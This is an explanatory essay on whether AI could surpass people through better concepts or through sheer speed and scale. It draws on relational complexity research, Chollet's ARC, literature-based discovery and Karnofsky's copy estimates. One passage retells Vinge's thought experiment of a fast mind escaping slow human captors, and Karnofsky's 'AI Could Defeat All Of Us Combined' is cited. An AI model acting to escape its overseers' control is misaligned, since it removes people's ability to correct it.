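
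### How many variables at once

Some relations connect more things than others. "Bigger than" connects two things, while a love triangle connects three people, two of whom love the third. *Processing Capacity Defined by Relational Complexity* (Halford, Wilson and Phillips, 1998) defines a task's relational complexity as the number of interacting variables that a person must consider together at the hardest step, using the least demanding strategy available.

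One of their examples is choosing a restaurant. If the choice depends only on how much money you have, it involves two variables, money and restaurant. If an important occasion also makes you spend more, but mainly when you have plenty, it involves three. If hunger makes you spend more too, except when you are really poor, it involves four, and you can no longer work out the effect of any one variable without knowing the others.

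The load is different from the amount to remember. "The boy the girl the man saw met slept" has only nine easy words. It means that the man saw the girl, the girl met the boy, and the boy slept. According to Halford and colleagues, the sentence is so hard because a reader has to find the subjects of three verbs and the objects of two of them at roughly the same time.

*Evaluating Relational Reasoning in LLMs with REL* (2026) applies the measure to matrix puzzles. By its count, the puzzle with the striped triangle is fairly easy, because a test-taker can get the shape from the column and then the stripes from the row, relating two known figures each time. In a harder matrix, the answer depends on the row and column together, so the test-taker has to relate all four known figures at once. The paper also reports that leading language models of late 2025 did worse as relational complexity rose,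 even when the total number of items stayed the same.

Halford and three colleagues looked for the human limit in *How many variables can humans process?* (2005). The limit is hard to measure because people simplify problems without noticing. *How Much Can Your Mind Keep Track Of?* (2005), a press account of the study, gives the example of a baker who treats "cream butter, sugar and egg together" as one step. The researchers needed unfamiliar problems that people could not easily break up, so they chose statistical interactions, in which the effect of one variable depends on the others.

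The researchers showed bar graphs of made-up data to thirty academic staff and graduate students in psychology and computer science, all used to interpreting data of this kind. Each participant had to complete a verbal description so that it fitted the graphs. In a two-way problem, people might prefer fresh cakes to frozen ones, and this preference might be stronger for carrot cakes than for chocolate cakes. A three-way problem adds another variable, such as whether the cakes have icing, and the participant has to say how it changes the effect of flavour on the preference. To keep the amount of reading similar, the researchers compared one three-way problem with two separate two-way problems, using eight bars in both cases.

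Participants were significantly slower and less accurate on four-way interactions than on three-way ones, and they did no better than chance on five-way ones. "I kept losing information," one participant said. The researchers concluded that four variables are about the most a person can process at once.

Thirty people solving one kind of problem are weak evidence for a limit on the whole species, and these participants were unusually well prepared. But the number fits other evidence. *Genetic Basis of a Cognitive Complexity Metric* gives the limit as two entities for most two-year-olds, three for most five-year-olds and four for young adults. Relational capacity is also linked to performance on intelligence tests. In one task, people watch for sets of three numbers that follow a rule. Checking that 2, 9 and 5 are all different means comparing three pairs and combining the results, whereas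 three identical numbers can be treated as one unit. *Relational Integration and Attentional Control Are Crucial to Fluid Intelligence* reports that as the rules become more complex, accuracy on this task falls and its correlation with fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, gets stronger. According to the study's full title, relational integration and control of attention matter "together but not alone", so relational capacity is probably only part of what such tests measure.

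### Amount and kind

If the limit is real, a mind that could relate six variables at once, rather than four, might be ahead of ours in kind and not just in amount. A child who can relate only two things at a time may know that Tom is taller than Ann and that Ann is taller than Raj. But to conclude that Tom is taller than Raj, the child has to fit all three people into one order, which requires relating three things at once. Thinking faster about each pair would not help. Similarly, there may be concepts as natural to a six-variable mind as the love triangle is to us, for which we have no word because nobody can hold all the parts in mind together. Such a mind would be an example of what Bostrom calls quality superintelligence.

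But people can get around their limit, and *Planning Following Stroke* describes the two main ways. *Segmentation* is splitting a task into steps and doing them one after another, and *chunking* is packing several variables into one. For example, velocity is distance divided by time, which makes three variables, but a driver reads it off a dial as a single number. With these methods and some paper, physicists routinely use equations with far more than four variables. So perhaps the six-variable mind would only reach the same results sooner.

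Both methods have drawbacks. A driver who treats velocity as a single number on a dial can't use it to work out what happens if the journey takes twice as long. Segmentation requires knowing where to cut, which can be the hardest part. Halford and colleagues discuss this puzzle: "Suppose five days after the day before yesterday is Friday." What day is tomorrow? Each step is easy once you have a plan. (The day before yesterday was Sunday, so today is Tuesday and tomorrow is Wednesday.) But to make the plan, you have to work out how several relations fit together, and they mean little separately.

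A larger relational capacity should therefore help most in discovering how to break a problem into parts, and least in following a method that somebody has already found. We may also be bad at noticing where we need it. In the University of Queensland's own account of the experiment (2005), Halford warned that an overloaded worker may simplify the task by ignoring some aspects of it, and so make the wrong decision. People who simplified a scientific problem this way could easily think they had understood it.

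Handling a hundred variables does not make a spreadsheet a superior mind. Halford and colleagues apply their limit to reasoning that people can redirect to new material. They exclude specialised processes such as vision, which handles much more information at once but only of one type, and which people cannot reprogram by thinking. A spreadsheet seems to belong in the same category as vision, because a person decides how its variables relate.

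### Skill for the information used

Chollet's definition makes the step from relations to learning. He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills, and his full formula averages over tasks and over possible courses of training. The contribution of one task is roughly

$$w \times S \times \frac{G}{P + E}.$$

- $S$ is the skill that the system ends up with, and $w$ is the value that we place on having this skill.
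- $P$ stands for priors, meaning how much of a solution the system contains before it starts. If the shortest program that solves the task is 1,000 bits long, and the untrained system supplies 100 of them, then $P$ is 0.1.
- $E$ stands for experience, the relevant new information that the system receives in training, on the same scale. A slow learner may need to meet the same information repeatedly, and it counts each time until the system absorbs it.
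- $G$ is the difficulty of generalising. It is the share of the solution still missing when you have both the untrained system and the simplest program that does perfectly in training. If this program already works on the real task, $G$ is zero.

Suppose that three systems reach the same skill at the same task.

| System | $P$ | $E$ | $G$ | $G/(P+E)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick learner | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 1.50 |
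| Slow learner | 0.10 | 1.10 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Pre-programmed system | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The quick learner, the slow learner and the pre-programmed system are equally skilled. The quick learner scores three times as high as the slow one because it needed less information. The pre-programmed system's built-in solution lowers its score in two ways, by increasing the denominator and by leaving the system almost nothing to generalise.

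This formula, like Legg and Hutter's, depends on the lengths of shortest programs, so nobody can calculate it exactly. Somebody also has to choose which tasks count and how much. Chollet presents his definition as useful for people building flexible systems, not as the only true one. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a philosophical dialogue about his proposal, accepts that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that such a broad concept reduces to it. This seems right, because most people would not consider a scientist unintelligent if she had stopped learning new skills but still used her old ones to solve hard problems.

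### One puzzle, two solvers

Chollet also built the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a test whose later versions have become standard for AI systems. Each task in the original shows a few pairs of coloured grids, 3.3 on average, in which a rule turns the first grid into the second. The test-taker then gets a new first grid and has three attempts to construct the second exactly.

Here is a made-up puzzle of this type, where 0 is an empty cell, 1 is red and 2 is blue. The two demonstrations are

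$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&0&0\\0&2&0\end{pmatrix} \to \begin{pmatrix}0&0&0\\0&0&0\\1&2&0\end{pmatrix} \qquad \begin{pmatrix}0&2&0\\0&0&0\\1&1&0\end{pmatrix} \to \begin{pmatrix}0&0&0\\0&2&0\\1&1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

and the test grid is

$$\begin{pmatrix}2&0&0\\0&0&0\\0&0&0\\0&0&0\\0&1&0\end{pmatrix} \to \; ?$$

A person will probably say that everything falls until it lands on something. The blue cell therefore drops to the bottom left corner, next to the red one. The rule works on a grid of any size.

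Suppose a program has six operations for solving the puzzle: mirror the grid left to right, flip it top to bottom, turn it a quarter clockwise, swap the colours, move every cell down one row if the space below is empty, and move every cell right one column if the space beside it is empty. It tries each operation alone, then every sequence of two, and keeps whatever reproduces both demonstrations. No single operation works, and of the 36 sequences of two, only "down, down" does. This is the shortest rule that fits the demonstrations, but it is wrong because it leaves the blue cell in the middle row of the test grid.

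Its designer can fix this by adding a seventh operation, "repeat the last step until nothing changes". The program now has at most 48 candidates to try, and "down, repeat" also fits the demonstrations. The program has no way to choose between the two rules, but it is allowed three attempts, so it can submit both answers, one of which is correct.

The person and the program have done equally well if only results matter, but the person is ahead on Spearman's account. The program ended up with "down, repeat", which is arguably the person's own rule in another notation, but it could not tell why this rule was better than "down, down". A person rejects "down, down" because falling things don't normally stop in mid-air.

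Under Chollet's formula, the comparison depends on when the designer chose the program's operations. Both solvers saw the same two demonstrations. The person also brought knowledge of how objects behave, which ARC allows because it assumes only knowledge close to what humans seem to have at birth. The program started with seven operations. If the designer added the seventh after seeing this puzzle, the designer supplied the skill, and the program deserves little credit. But if the designer chose all seven in advance, the program may have started with less relevant information than the person, and would then score higher. The number of candidates it tried makes no difference, because the formula does not count computation. Chollet lists computation, time, energy and risk as factors that others could add.

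Anyone who thinks the enumerating program is obviously less intelligent probably wants the definition of intelligence to include computation. The program needed at most 48 tries to find a two-step rule. For a six-step rule, the same seven operations give about 100,000 candidates, and a hundred operations would give a trillion. A person who sees that things fall skips nearly all of these candidates.

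The same disagreement affects larger claims about AI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) uses evidence from 2024 and 2025 to check one such claim against several kinds of definition. The claim is that current systems have artificial general intelligence because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. It held only under definitions based on performance, not under those based on psychological test profiles or learning efficiency. More recent evidence might change some of these results, but the definitions would still measure different things.

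### Making more of the same

Ng (2025), in *On the Definition of Intelligence*, starts from a property of analogy and defines intelligence as the ability to produce new examples of a concept from given ones. Unlike the earlier proposal, this definition leaves out efficiency. The resemblance between examples can be very abstract. Given a horse as an example of a way for people to travel, an intelligent system might suggest a car.

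To make this exact, Ng uses a set of judges $F$, which may be people or programs. Each judge $f$ gives every item a score between 0 and 1. Write $S$ for the examples, $\hat{S}$ for the system's own products, and $\sigma$ for a way of summarising scores, such as taking the average. The system is intelligent about this concept, to within a tolerance $\varepsilon$, if for every judge

$$\left|\, \sigma(f(S)) - \sigma(f(\hat{S})) \,\right| \le \varepsilon.$$

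Suppose the most discerning judge gives genuine pictures in some style an average score of 0.90 and the system's pictures an average of 0.84. The gap is 0.06, so the system passes if the tolerance is 0.1 and fails if it is 0.05.

Ng accepts that systems relying on memorisation or exhaustive enumeration can count as intelligent, as can a frozen language model that can no longer learn. The enumerating program would therefore count as intelligent on the falling-cells puzzle. He considers learning efficiency important but separate from intelligence, so a system can be highly intelligent and still learn very inefficiently.

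Separating the two is useful, but the definition seems too broad. Because it doesn't require the products to be new, a system that only copied the examples it received would get a gap of zero from every judge and count as perfectly intelligent about any concept. The choice of judges also matters a great deal, as the choice of reference machine does for Legg and Hutter. If the judges look only at the colours of a picture, the system only has to match the colours.

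### Puzzles made by humans

A common objection to the relations view is that its tests are puzzles that humans invented and happen to be good at. Chen argues that existing definitions of intelligence are modeled on humans and are therefore unsuitable for comparing humans with AI.

Chollet admits the bias and defends it. He thinks human intelligence is specialised, like human physical fitness. A very fit person can run, swim and climb, but could not survive on Venus. People are good at finding a short route through a small number of points on a map. When asked for the longest route, they do worse than a simple rule that always goes to the farthest remaining point. They handle shapes well in two dimensions, less well in three and hardly at all in four. Since nobody has a universal scale, he prefers to measure AI openly against the range of tasks that matter to humans.

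This is honest, but it limits what the measure can show. A system with a low score is worse than people at learning what people learn, but it might be much better at something else that turns out to matter. Tests that consist only of tasks humans can do also have a ceiling. Raven's matrices, for example, could not distinguish a mind that can relate six variables at once from a very good human, because both would get full marks.

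Test designers can make their tests harder while still treating intelligence as grasping relations. *Evaluating Relational Reasoning in LLMs with REL* extends Raven's matrices to blocks of numbers in three or more dimensions, where a missing number can depend on up to 26 neighbours in three dimensions and 80 in four. Such puzzles may not require relating 80 things at once, because a solver who already knows that the rule is "add up the neighbours" can add them one at a time. But finding the rule is harder to do one neighbour at a time, and designers can set that task for minds quite unlike ours.

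### When efficiency matters

The more serious objection is that people affected by a system have little reason to care how efficiently it learned, just as the owner of a burgled safe has little reason to care how many combinations the thief tried. Copying strengthens this objection because, unlike a person's training, a model's training benefits every copy. Learning that looks very wasteful for each skill may therefore be efficient when averaged over every use of that skill.

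Efficient learning still matters when examples are scarce. There is no large collection of past cases for a new disease in its first week, or for a financial crisis unlike earlier ones, so a system that needs millions of examples will be of little help. But people have often misjudged which skills are impractical to collect enough data for. In 2019 Chollet gave driving as an example, citing a report that 30 million training situations had not been enough to teach a network to drive by plain supervised learning. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several cities, so this skill apparently could be achieved with enough data and engineering.

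A system that reached its present skill from a few examples will probably also cope when circumstances change in ways nobody has tested, but one that needed examples of nearly everything may not.

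## The case that handling more material is enough

A system that learns inefficiently can still get a great deal done if the work is mostly reading and trying things that aren't very difficult. This is the main reason to think AI could have far more impact than people without having better ideas. The argument has four premises.

1. In much valuable work, the limit is how much somebody can read or try, and not how hard each step is.
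2. AI systems can do the individual steps about as well as people.
3. They can do vastly more of the steps in the same time.
4. Somebody can act on the results, either a person or the system itself.

If all four premises are true, an AI system with no better concepts than ours could achieve far more than people can in this kind of work. The conclusion doesn't extend to work where everybody is stuck because nobody has the right idea. The second premise also excludes cases like the novelist Vernor Vinge's example of a dog whose mind runs at very high speed, because a dog can't do the steps at any speed.

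"About as well" can mean different things in different tasks. Suppose a system gets 1% of its steps wrong. If it reads 100 papers separately, it will misread about one of them, and the other 99 readings are still useful. If it takes 100 steps, each depending on the one before, it finishes without a mistake only about 37% of the time ($0.99^{100}$). So the argument is most convincing for work that splits into separate pieces, or where somebody can check each step before the next.

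### How fast people think and read

People process information slowly by almost any engineering standard. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) puts the information throughput of human behaviour at about 10 bits a second, where one bit is the answer to one well-chosen yes-or-no question. A typical American home internet connection downloads about 262 million bits a second, according to The New York Times (2024).

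The 10 bits include only information that affects how a task turns out. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains this with typing: pressing a different key counts, but pressing the same key slightly harder does not, because the text comes out the same. An advanced typist manages 120 words a minute, or two words a second. At five characters a word, and about one bit a character because English is so predictable, this gives

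$$2 \times 5 \times 1 = 10 \text{ bits per second.}$$

Slow typing or speech doesn't seem to be the explanation. In blindfolded speedcubing, competitors study a Rubik's cube and then solve it without looking. The cube has about $2^{65}$ possible arrangements, and a recent record holder memorized the one in front of them in roughly 5.5 seconds. That is 11.8 bits a second, with no typing or speaking involved.

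Zheng and Meister's table suggests that the 10 bits a second they call a speed limit is a rough average. The table puts memorising binary digits at about 5 bits a second, memorising a deck of cards at 18, and reading English at 28 to 45. These differences hardly matter next to the billion bits a second they estimate our senses take in.

They also stress that people think about one thing at a time. Even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one after another, although a player who could follow several lines at once would have a powerful advantage. A company that runs many copies of a model gets something close to this, except that each copy's findings are unavailable to the others until it passes them on.

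In some tasks speed is enough by itself. Zheng and Meister mention tournaments of the video game StarCraft, where programs may play against people only if the organisers slow the programs to a human rate of actions. But they also say that machines will clearly excel at every task people now do, simply because computing power doubles every two years. That prediction doesn't follow from human slowness alone. It also needs the second premise, because a machine that can't do a task at all gains nothing from running twice as fast.

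The number of tokens that a language model reads should also be compared with the number of words that a person reads, not with the 10 bits a second. Zheng and Meister's standard for the typist measures output, so a model that reads a million tokens and answers "yes" has produced one bit. *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2024) combined 190 studies with 18,573 participants and found that adults read English non-fiction silently at an average of 238 words a minute, with most between 175 and 300.

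Reading speed may also depend on the reader's purpose. The reading researcher Carver, whose work Brysbaert reviews, thought that people have five speeds, like the gears of a car. He put memorising at 138 words a minute, learning for a test at 200, ordinary reading at 300, skimming at 450 and scanning for particular words at 650. Brysbaert finds no good evidence for separate gears, apart from the difference between reading and scanning. He also cites a review of speed reading which concluded that nobody can exceed 1,000 words a minute without severe loss of understanding.

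### Ten thousand papers

Suppose a researcher wants to read 10,000 scientific papers of 5,000 words each. At 238 words a minute, those 50 million words would take her about 3,500 hours, or 20 months of 40-hour weeks. Scanning at 650 words a minute would take about 1,300 hours, but she would find only the words she was already looking for.

The same papers come to about 67 million tokens. A model can read faster than it writes because it can process many tokens of an existing text at once. If 100 copies of a model each read 5,000 tokens a second, together they finish in a little over two minutes. That rate is a round number chosen for the example, and real rates depend on the model, the hardware and the length of the text. At a tenth of that rate, the 100 copies need 22 minutes and a single copy needs 37 hours, so a tenfold error in the assumed rate makes little difference to the comparison.

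A person who read eight hours a day for sixty years would get through about 2.5 billion words. At the assumed rate, the 100 copies would read that many in less than two hours.

The gap is much smaller when AI is compared with an institution. A hundred people could divide up the 10,000 papers and finish in 35 hours each, which is less than a working week. Institutions rarely do this because 3,500 hours of expert time is expensive, so one thing AI changes is the price. The drawback of dividing the papers, whether among people or copies of an AI, is that each reader has read only 100 of the 10,000.

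### Fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome

Medicine provides the best-known example of what readers miss when they divide up a literature. In Raynaud's syndrome, blood vessel spasms cut off blood to the fingers, usually in the cold. In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, suggested that fish oil might help.

He found this by comparing two sets of published articles, working by hand from their titles, as *A systematic review on literature-based discovery workflow* describes. Articles on Raynaud's linked it to thick blood and to platelets (the cells that form clots) that clump together too readily. Articles on fish oil reported that it contains a fatty acid, EPA, which thins the blood and reduces clumping. Nobody had published the obvious conclusion that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's.

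The pattern later became known as the ABC model. If one literature connects $A$ with $B$, and a separate literature connects $B$ with $C$, then $A$ may affect $C$. Here $A$ is fish oil, $B$ is the condition of the blood and $C$ is Raynaud's. The inference is about as easy as scientific inferences get. According to *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining*, Swanson was a mathematician by background, not a physician. He called such findings "undiscovered public knowledge" because researchers had published every part of them but were unaware of the related work in other fields. He used similar methods to connect magnesium with migraine, and the hormone somatomedin C with the amino acid arginine.

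A small trial gave the fish oil idea some support. *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989) describes 32 patients who took twelve capsules a day of either fish oil or olive oil, without knowing which. Researchers cooled the patients' hands and timed how long blood flow took to stop. In the fish oil group, the median time rose from about 31 minutes to 47 after six weeks. Among patients with primary Raynaud's, which has no underlying disease, five of the eleven on fish oil stopped having attacks in the test, compared with one of the nine on olive oil. Patients whose Raynaud's came from another disease did not benefit.

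Swanson (1989), in *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources*, cited an early report of this trial as support for his method. *Recent Advances and Future Directions in Literature-Based Discovery* (2025) goes further and says that clinical research confirmed the hypothesis. That seems too strong for a trial of 32 patients that found a benefit in only one form of the condition. But the example supports the first premise even if fish oil isn't a cure, because reading both literatures was enough to find a hypothesis worth testing that no expert on either had proposed.

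### Papers that nobody reads together

This example also raises the main objection to the argument. Swanson noticed the connection because he looked at both literatures. If one copy of a model reads about fish oil and another reads about Raynaud's, each is in the same position as the specialists were.

Each of the 10,000 papers is about 6,700 tokens long, so a context window of one million tokens holds 150 of them, and the whole collection fills about 67 windows. Each window contains $150 \times 149 / 2 = 11,175$ pairs of papers, which makes about 745,000 pairs across all the windows, but the full collection has about 50 million. After two minutes the copies have read every word, but only 1.5% of the pairs have been in the same window.

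More processing can fix this, up to a point. If we split the papers into 134 groups of at most 75 and load every combination of two groups into a window together, every pair of papers will share a window at least once. This takes 8,911 windows, or about 8.9 billion tokens of reading, which the 100 copies finish in about five hours. The same method works for discoveries that depend on three or four papers, but the amount of reading grows quickly.

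| Papers that must be together | Possible combinations | Windows needed | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 million | 8,911 | 5 hours |
| 3 | 167 billion | 1.3 million | 30 days |
| 4 | 416 trillion | 220 million | 14 years |

(These times are optimistic, since they leave no room in the window for instructions or answers, and a model usually slows down as its window fills.)

So a hundred copies can make Swanson's kind of discovery just by reading enough, but they can't go much further without some idea of which papers belong together. Ten times as many copies would cut the 14 years to about 17 months, which would bring combinations of four papers within reach but not combinations of five.

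Other methods need less processing. Copies of the model could summarise every paper, and one copy could then look at all the summaries at once. A window of a million tokens has room for 100 tokens, or about 75 words, on each of the 10,000 papers. Swanson managed with much less, because he used titles. But whoever writes a summary has to decide what to keep before anybody knows what will matter, so the summary of a paper on fish oil and heart disease might well leave out blood viscosity.

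Alternatively, the copies could list every claim in every paper in a standard form, such as "fish oil lowers blood viscosity", and an ordinary database could match the claims that share a term. This covers all 50 million pairs without putting any two papers in the same window. Researchers on literature-based discovery, the field that grew out of Swanson's work, have tried versions of this method for decades. *Recent Advances and Future Directions in Literature-Based Discovery* notes that they have relied on fixed medical vocabularies, which restrict the search to areas those vocabularies cover well. A language model can probably do without a fixed list, since it can match phrases that mean the same thing, such as "thick blood" and "high viscosity". The results would then depend partly on how well the model handles language, and not only on how much it reads.

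Putting two papers in the same window also doesn't guarantee that a model will connect them. The simplest tests of long context windows hide a sentence in a very long text and ask about it. Passing such a test is necessary, but it is easier than what Swanson did, because the question specifies what to find. A reader of his two literatures would have had to notice that two unremarkable facts among thousands belonged together, without being asked about either. A model could do very well on these tests and still be bad at noticing such connections, so the advertised size of a context window is a poor guide to how many discoveries a model would make with it.

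### Too many leads

A model that checks every pair of papers can report too many connections. If it examined all 50 million pairs and wrongly reported a promising connection in one out of every 10,000, it would produce 5,000 false leads, and somebody would have to separate them from the good ones.

*Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships* illustrates how hard this was for earlier programs. Its program looked for everything that shared connections with Raynaud's. Ranked by the number of shared connections, fish oil came 1,025th. In the same kind of search starting from migraine, magnesium came 166th. A more elaborate statistical measure ranked them lower, at 1,512th and 458th. Researchers already knew about some of the connections ranked ahead of them, but a person would still have had plenty to read.

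According to the same study, Swanson compared two literatures he had already chosen, rather than starting from the disease and going through every substance that might help. At least part of his achievement was therefore choosing the right two. This weakens the claim that reading was all that was missing, since a program that has to consider every pair is doing a harder job than he did.

Choosing which candidates to test is important because trials take patients and time. The fish oil trial needed 32 patients and 17 weeks, so testing 1,025 candidates in the same way would take 32,800 patients. Real-world delays like those 17 weeks can limit what any amount of reading achieves.

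The usual solution has been to have experts validate the hypotheses, refine the results and judge which are relevant. Someone who accepts the four premises can answer that judging a lead is a step like any other. If a model can do it about as well as an expert, it can judge all 5,000 leads in minutes, and only the best fifty need a human reader. This seems right, but it makes the second premise much harder to satisfy, because the model must do more than understand what a paper says. It must also know which of several thousand plausible ideas deserves a clinical trial, which is close to the hardest thing scientists do. The argument works where such judgements are easy to check or where models can already make them.

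### Hundreds of millions of copies

The same argument applies to work other than reading. If a model could do a whole job, its owner could run enough copies to make up a workforce. Holden Karnofsky estimated how many copies in the Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*.

He assumes an AI system that can do more or less any intellectual task that a person working remotely could do, and no more than that. A FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on a computer. He supposes that training the system takes $10^{30}$ FLOP and that running one copy takes $10^{14}$ FLOP a second. The computation used for training would then be enough to run the system for

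$$\frac{10^{30}}{10^{14}} = 10^{16} \text{ seconds} \approx 300 \text{ million years.}$$

Whoever trained the system could therefore use the same amount of computation again to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. Karnofsky writes that this would be more than a thousand times the number of people who work at Google, and 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population.

Both inputs are guesses. They come from a report in which Ajeya Cotra estimated the computing needs of future AI from those of the brain, and Karnofsky adjusted its central figures to fit a system arriving around 2036. If running a copy takes ten times as much computation as he assumes, and his training figure is unchanged, the number of copies falls to 30 million, which is still far more than the staff of any company. The conclusion depends mainly on the ratio between the two inputs. If training a system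 takes vastly more computation than running it, its owner will be able to run a great many copies.

The owner can also let each copy of the model work longer on a problem, which may improve its answers but leaves less computation for other copies. If each good answer takes a hundred times as much computation, the owner has, in effect, 3 million workers instead of 300 million.

Cold Takes says explicitly that these workers are not superintelligent, so this is a good example of an argument from quantity alone. But the argument depends on a very strong form of the second premise. The model in the 10,000-paper example only has to be able to read a paper, while Karnofsky's has to do nearly everything a remote worker does, including noticing when a plan has gone wrong and deciding what to do next. If the model is bad at one essential part of a job, all 300 million copies are bad at it.

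### Speed, scale, scope and sophistication

AI doesn't always have to match people to replace them. In *Where AI Provides Value*, on Schneier on Security, the security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders expect that AI will often do a job worse than a person would. They think people will use it anyway where it has an advantage in one of four respects.

- *Speed.* A person with the right tools can sharpen a blurry picture, but not every frame of a long video in time to be useful.
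- *Scale.* A marketer can guess which advertisement would suit one customer. Advertisers use AI models to make this kind of decision thousands of times a second, for people all over the internet.
- *Scope.* A chatbot can write passable essays in many languages and passable code in many programming languages. Specialists may beat it at each of these, but no single person can do them all.
- *Sophistication.* An AI system can take account of more factors, and of more complicated interactions between them, than a person can follow. Their example is AlphaFold2, a model with 93 million adjustable numbers that predicts how proteins fold.

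Speed, scale and scope all support the argument, and with them it needs only a weaker second premise, since a system that is "merely good and fast" can be worth having if nobody could afford to have people do the work. Sophistication is different because it involves taking account of many interacting variables. This is close to what Halford and colleagues meant by relational complexity, and they found that people can manage only about four variables. If AlphaFold2 uses interactions between parts of a protein that no biologist could follow, its advantage over people at this task seems to be one of kind, not just speed. Successes like AlphaFold2 are therefore weak evidence that quantity alone is enough.

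Schneier on Security also describes cases where the first premise is false. Suggested replies for text messages annoy people because short messages are already quick and easy to write, and using a suggestion makes them less sincere. Many customer service chatbots are unpopular for a similar reason, since their scale benefits the company but customers want somebody to solve their problem.

Schneier and Sanders think that the greatest effects on society will come where a change of degree becomes a change of kind. Their example is high-frequency trading, in which computers buy and sell shares faster than any person could. It allows strategies that did not exist before and creates new risks. The example supports the argument well, because a human trader might understand such a strategy perfectly and still be unable to use it, as the opportunity is gone before he can press a key. The computer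 can use it because it is faster, even without a better concept of the market.

### Experience as time

Venkatesh Rao, in the newsletter Contraptions, goes further and suggests thinking of AI as "Artificial Time" instead of artificial intelligence. In his view, a trained model contains far more experience than anyone could gain in a lifetime, and people who use it in effect become older. He describes such systems as living in "superhistory". Rao says the chess champion Magnus Carlsen, who grew up practising against computers, may really be 200 years old as a player, though Rao admits he made up the number.

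Rao's best point is that machines can share experience more fully than people can. A person who learns from an essay gets the writer's conclusions but not the years of observation behind them, so people can't think with two lifetimes' worth of data. Self-driving cars can pool the raw recordings from thousands of vehicles, and each car then benefits from far more driving than any human will ever do.

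But he also argues that most human experience is repetition. He guesses that a century in a stable town of 10,000 people amounts to 230 years of distinct experience rather than a million. If he is even roughly right, this is a problem for the view that more material is enough. A system reading the records of such a town would learn most of what they contain early on. Scientific papers repeat one another too, though presumably less, so fifty million words may contain much less than a hundred times as much information as half a million.

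Rao answers that machines can generate new experience for themselves. The program AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go by playing against itself, without any record of human games. He expects that somebody will soon do the same for hiring by turning it into a similar game. This seems much too optimistic. A Go program gets the result as soon as a game ends, and can play millions of games. An employer may need a year to find out whether someone was a good choice, and never finds out how the rejected candidates would have done.

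People often mention Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, alongside these writers because of his phrase "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he imagines millions of copies of a model working much faster than people. But he also assumes that each copy is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. If these copies transformed science, we could not tell how much was due to their number and how much to their intelligence.

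## The case that better concepts are needed

The argument from quantity assumes that an AI system can already do each step of the work about as well as a person. Critics reply that the most important work requires someone to have the right idea first, and that a mind without the necessary concepts won't find that idea however long it searches.

### A fast dog and a fast person

Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, distinguished two ways a mind could be ahead of ours. "Weak superhumanity" is a human-level mind that runs very fast, which Bostrom later called speed superintelligence. "Strong superhumanity" is something more than that, though Vinge found it hard to say exactly what. To illustrate the difference, he imagined a dog's mind running at very high speed and asked, "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?"

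A dog that could think for a thousand years would presumably still not discover prime numbers. There are at least 500 million dogs in the world, and together they live through more than a million years every day, yet none has discovered them. (Dogs can't pool what they learn, but one dog thinking for a thousand years couldn't take notes either.) More speed only gives a mind more time to use the abilities it already has, so if a dog's chance of discovering prime numbers in a year is zero, its chance in a thousand years is also zero. If the yearly chance were tiny but not zero, a dog would probably succeed given enough years, so the example depends on our confidence that dogs can't do this at all.

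Evolution did eventually produce human insight from animal minds. Vinge describes natural selection as trying things out in the world itself, whereas people can try them out in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. But evolution changed the animals' minds, and running a dog's mind faster doesn't. Similarly, extra processing during training changes an AI model and might give it new concepts, while extra processing after training only lets the same model do more. The dog example is therefore mainly an objection to relying on extra processing after training.

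Vinge himself thought a fast human-level mind would be formidable, and the example doesn't show otherwise. He asks the reader to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. If a master takes ten seconds to answer a question, the prisoner has nearly four months to plan the next one, and a day outside lasts about 2,700 years for the prisoner. Vinge had little doubt that the prisoner would escape.

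He did expect such a mind to burn out within a few weeks of outside time. Elsewhere in the essay he writes that a mind whose capacity never grows would, after a few thousand years, resemble "a repeating tape loop" more than a person. At a million times human speed, it would reach that point in a day or two of outside time. So a mind that is only faster may soon run out of new thoughts, though only after several thousand years of thinking.

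David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist and a founder of quantum computing, gives a better example of a missing concept in *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, a conversation with the psychologist Steven Pinker that Walker published. If you had asked someone in 1900 what knowledge the world would need to produce plenty of electricity in 2000, they would never have mentioned the properties of the uranium atom. A machine built in 1900 that couldn't think about uranium could never have invented nuclear power. Deutsch thinks that restricting a machine's ideas in this way will always lead to a dead end eventually.

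This argument is convincing for a machine with a fixed stock of concepts. But "no better concepts than ours" can also describe a system that starts with our concepts and is as good as we are at forming new ones. The physicists of 1900 had no concept of nuclear fission, but they and their successors developed one within forty years. A faster system like them would presumably have done so sooner, provided that somebody did the experiments.

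### Computing anything with pencil and paper

Some people think that no mind could be ahead of ours the way we are ahead of dogs. Their argument comes from the theory of computation. In 1936 Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, one at a time, according to a fixed table of rules. He showed that one such machine, now called a universal Turing machine, can imitate any other when given that machine's rules on its tape.

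1. A universal Turing machine can carry out any computation that any other computer can.
2. A person can do whatever a universal Turing machine does, given enough time, pencils and paper. In Sana's *David Deutsch*, a podcast interview, Deutsch says that our ability to do mental arithmetic is enough to prove this.
3. Whatever a superior mind does to reach its answers is some computation.
4. So a person could carry out the same computation and reach the same answers.

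If this is right, any difference in quality between us and a superior mind is really a difference in speed and memory. The dog isn't a counterexample, because nobody can teach a dog to follow a table of rules. Some people doubt the third step because they think a computer could never have experiences, but a system could presumably give the same answers without them.

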